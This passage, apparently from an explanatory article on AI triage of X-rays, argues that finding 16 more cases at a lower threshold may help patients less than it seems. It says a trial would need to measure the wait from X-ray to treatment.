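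Such a study would settle the question of detection, but the benefit to patients could be much smaller than the gain in detection. In the triage example, the lower threshold finds 16 more cases. If all 16 were large, then judging by the Tokyo figures, specialists working alone would have missed about one of them and trainees about five. The added cases are probably fainter than average, so doctors might miss more than that. For the cases doctors would have caught anyway, the software could only save time. To measure that benefit, a trial would have to record how long each patient waited between the X-ray and treatment, and whether the wait did any harm.
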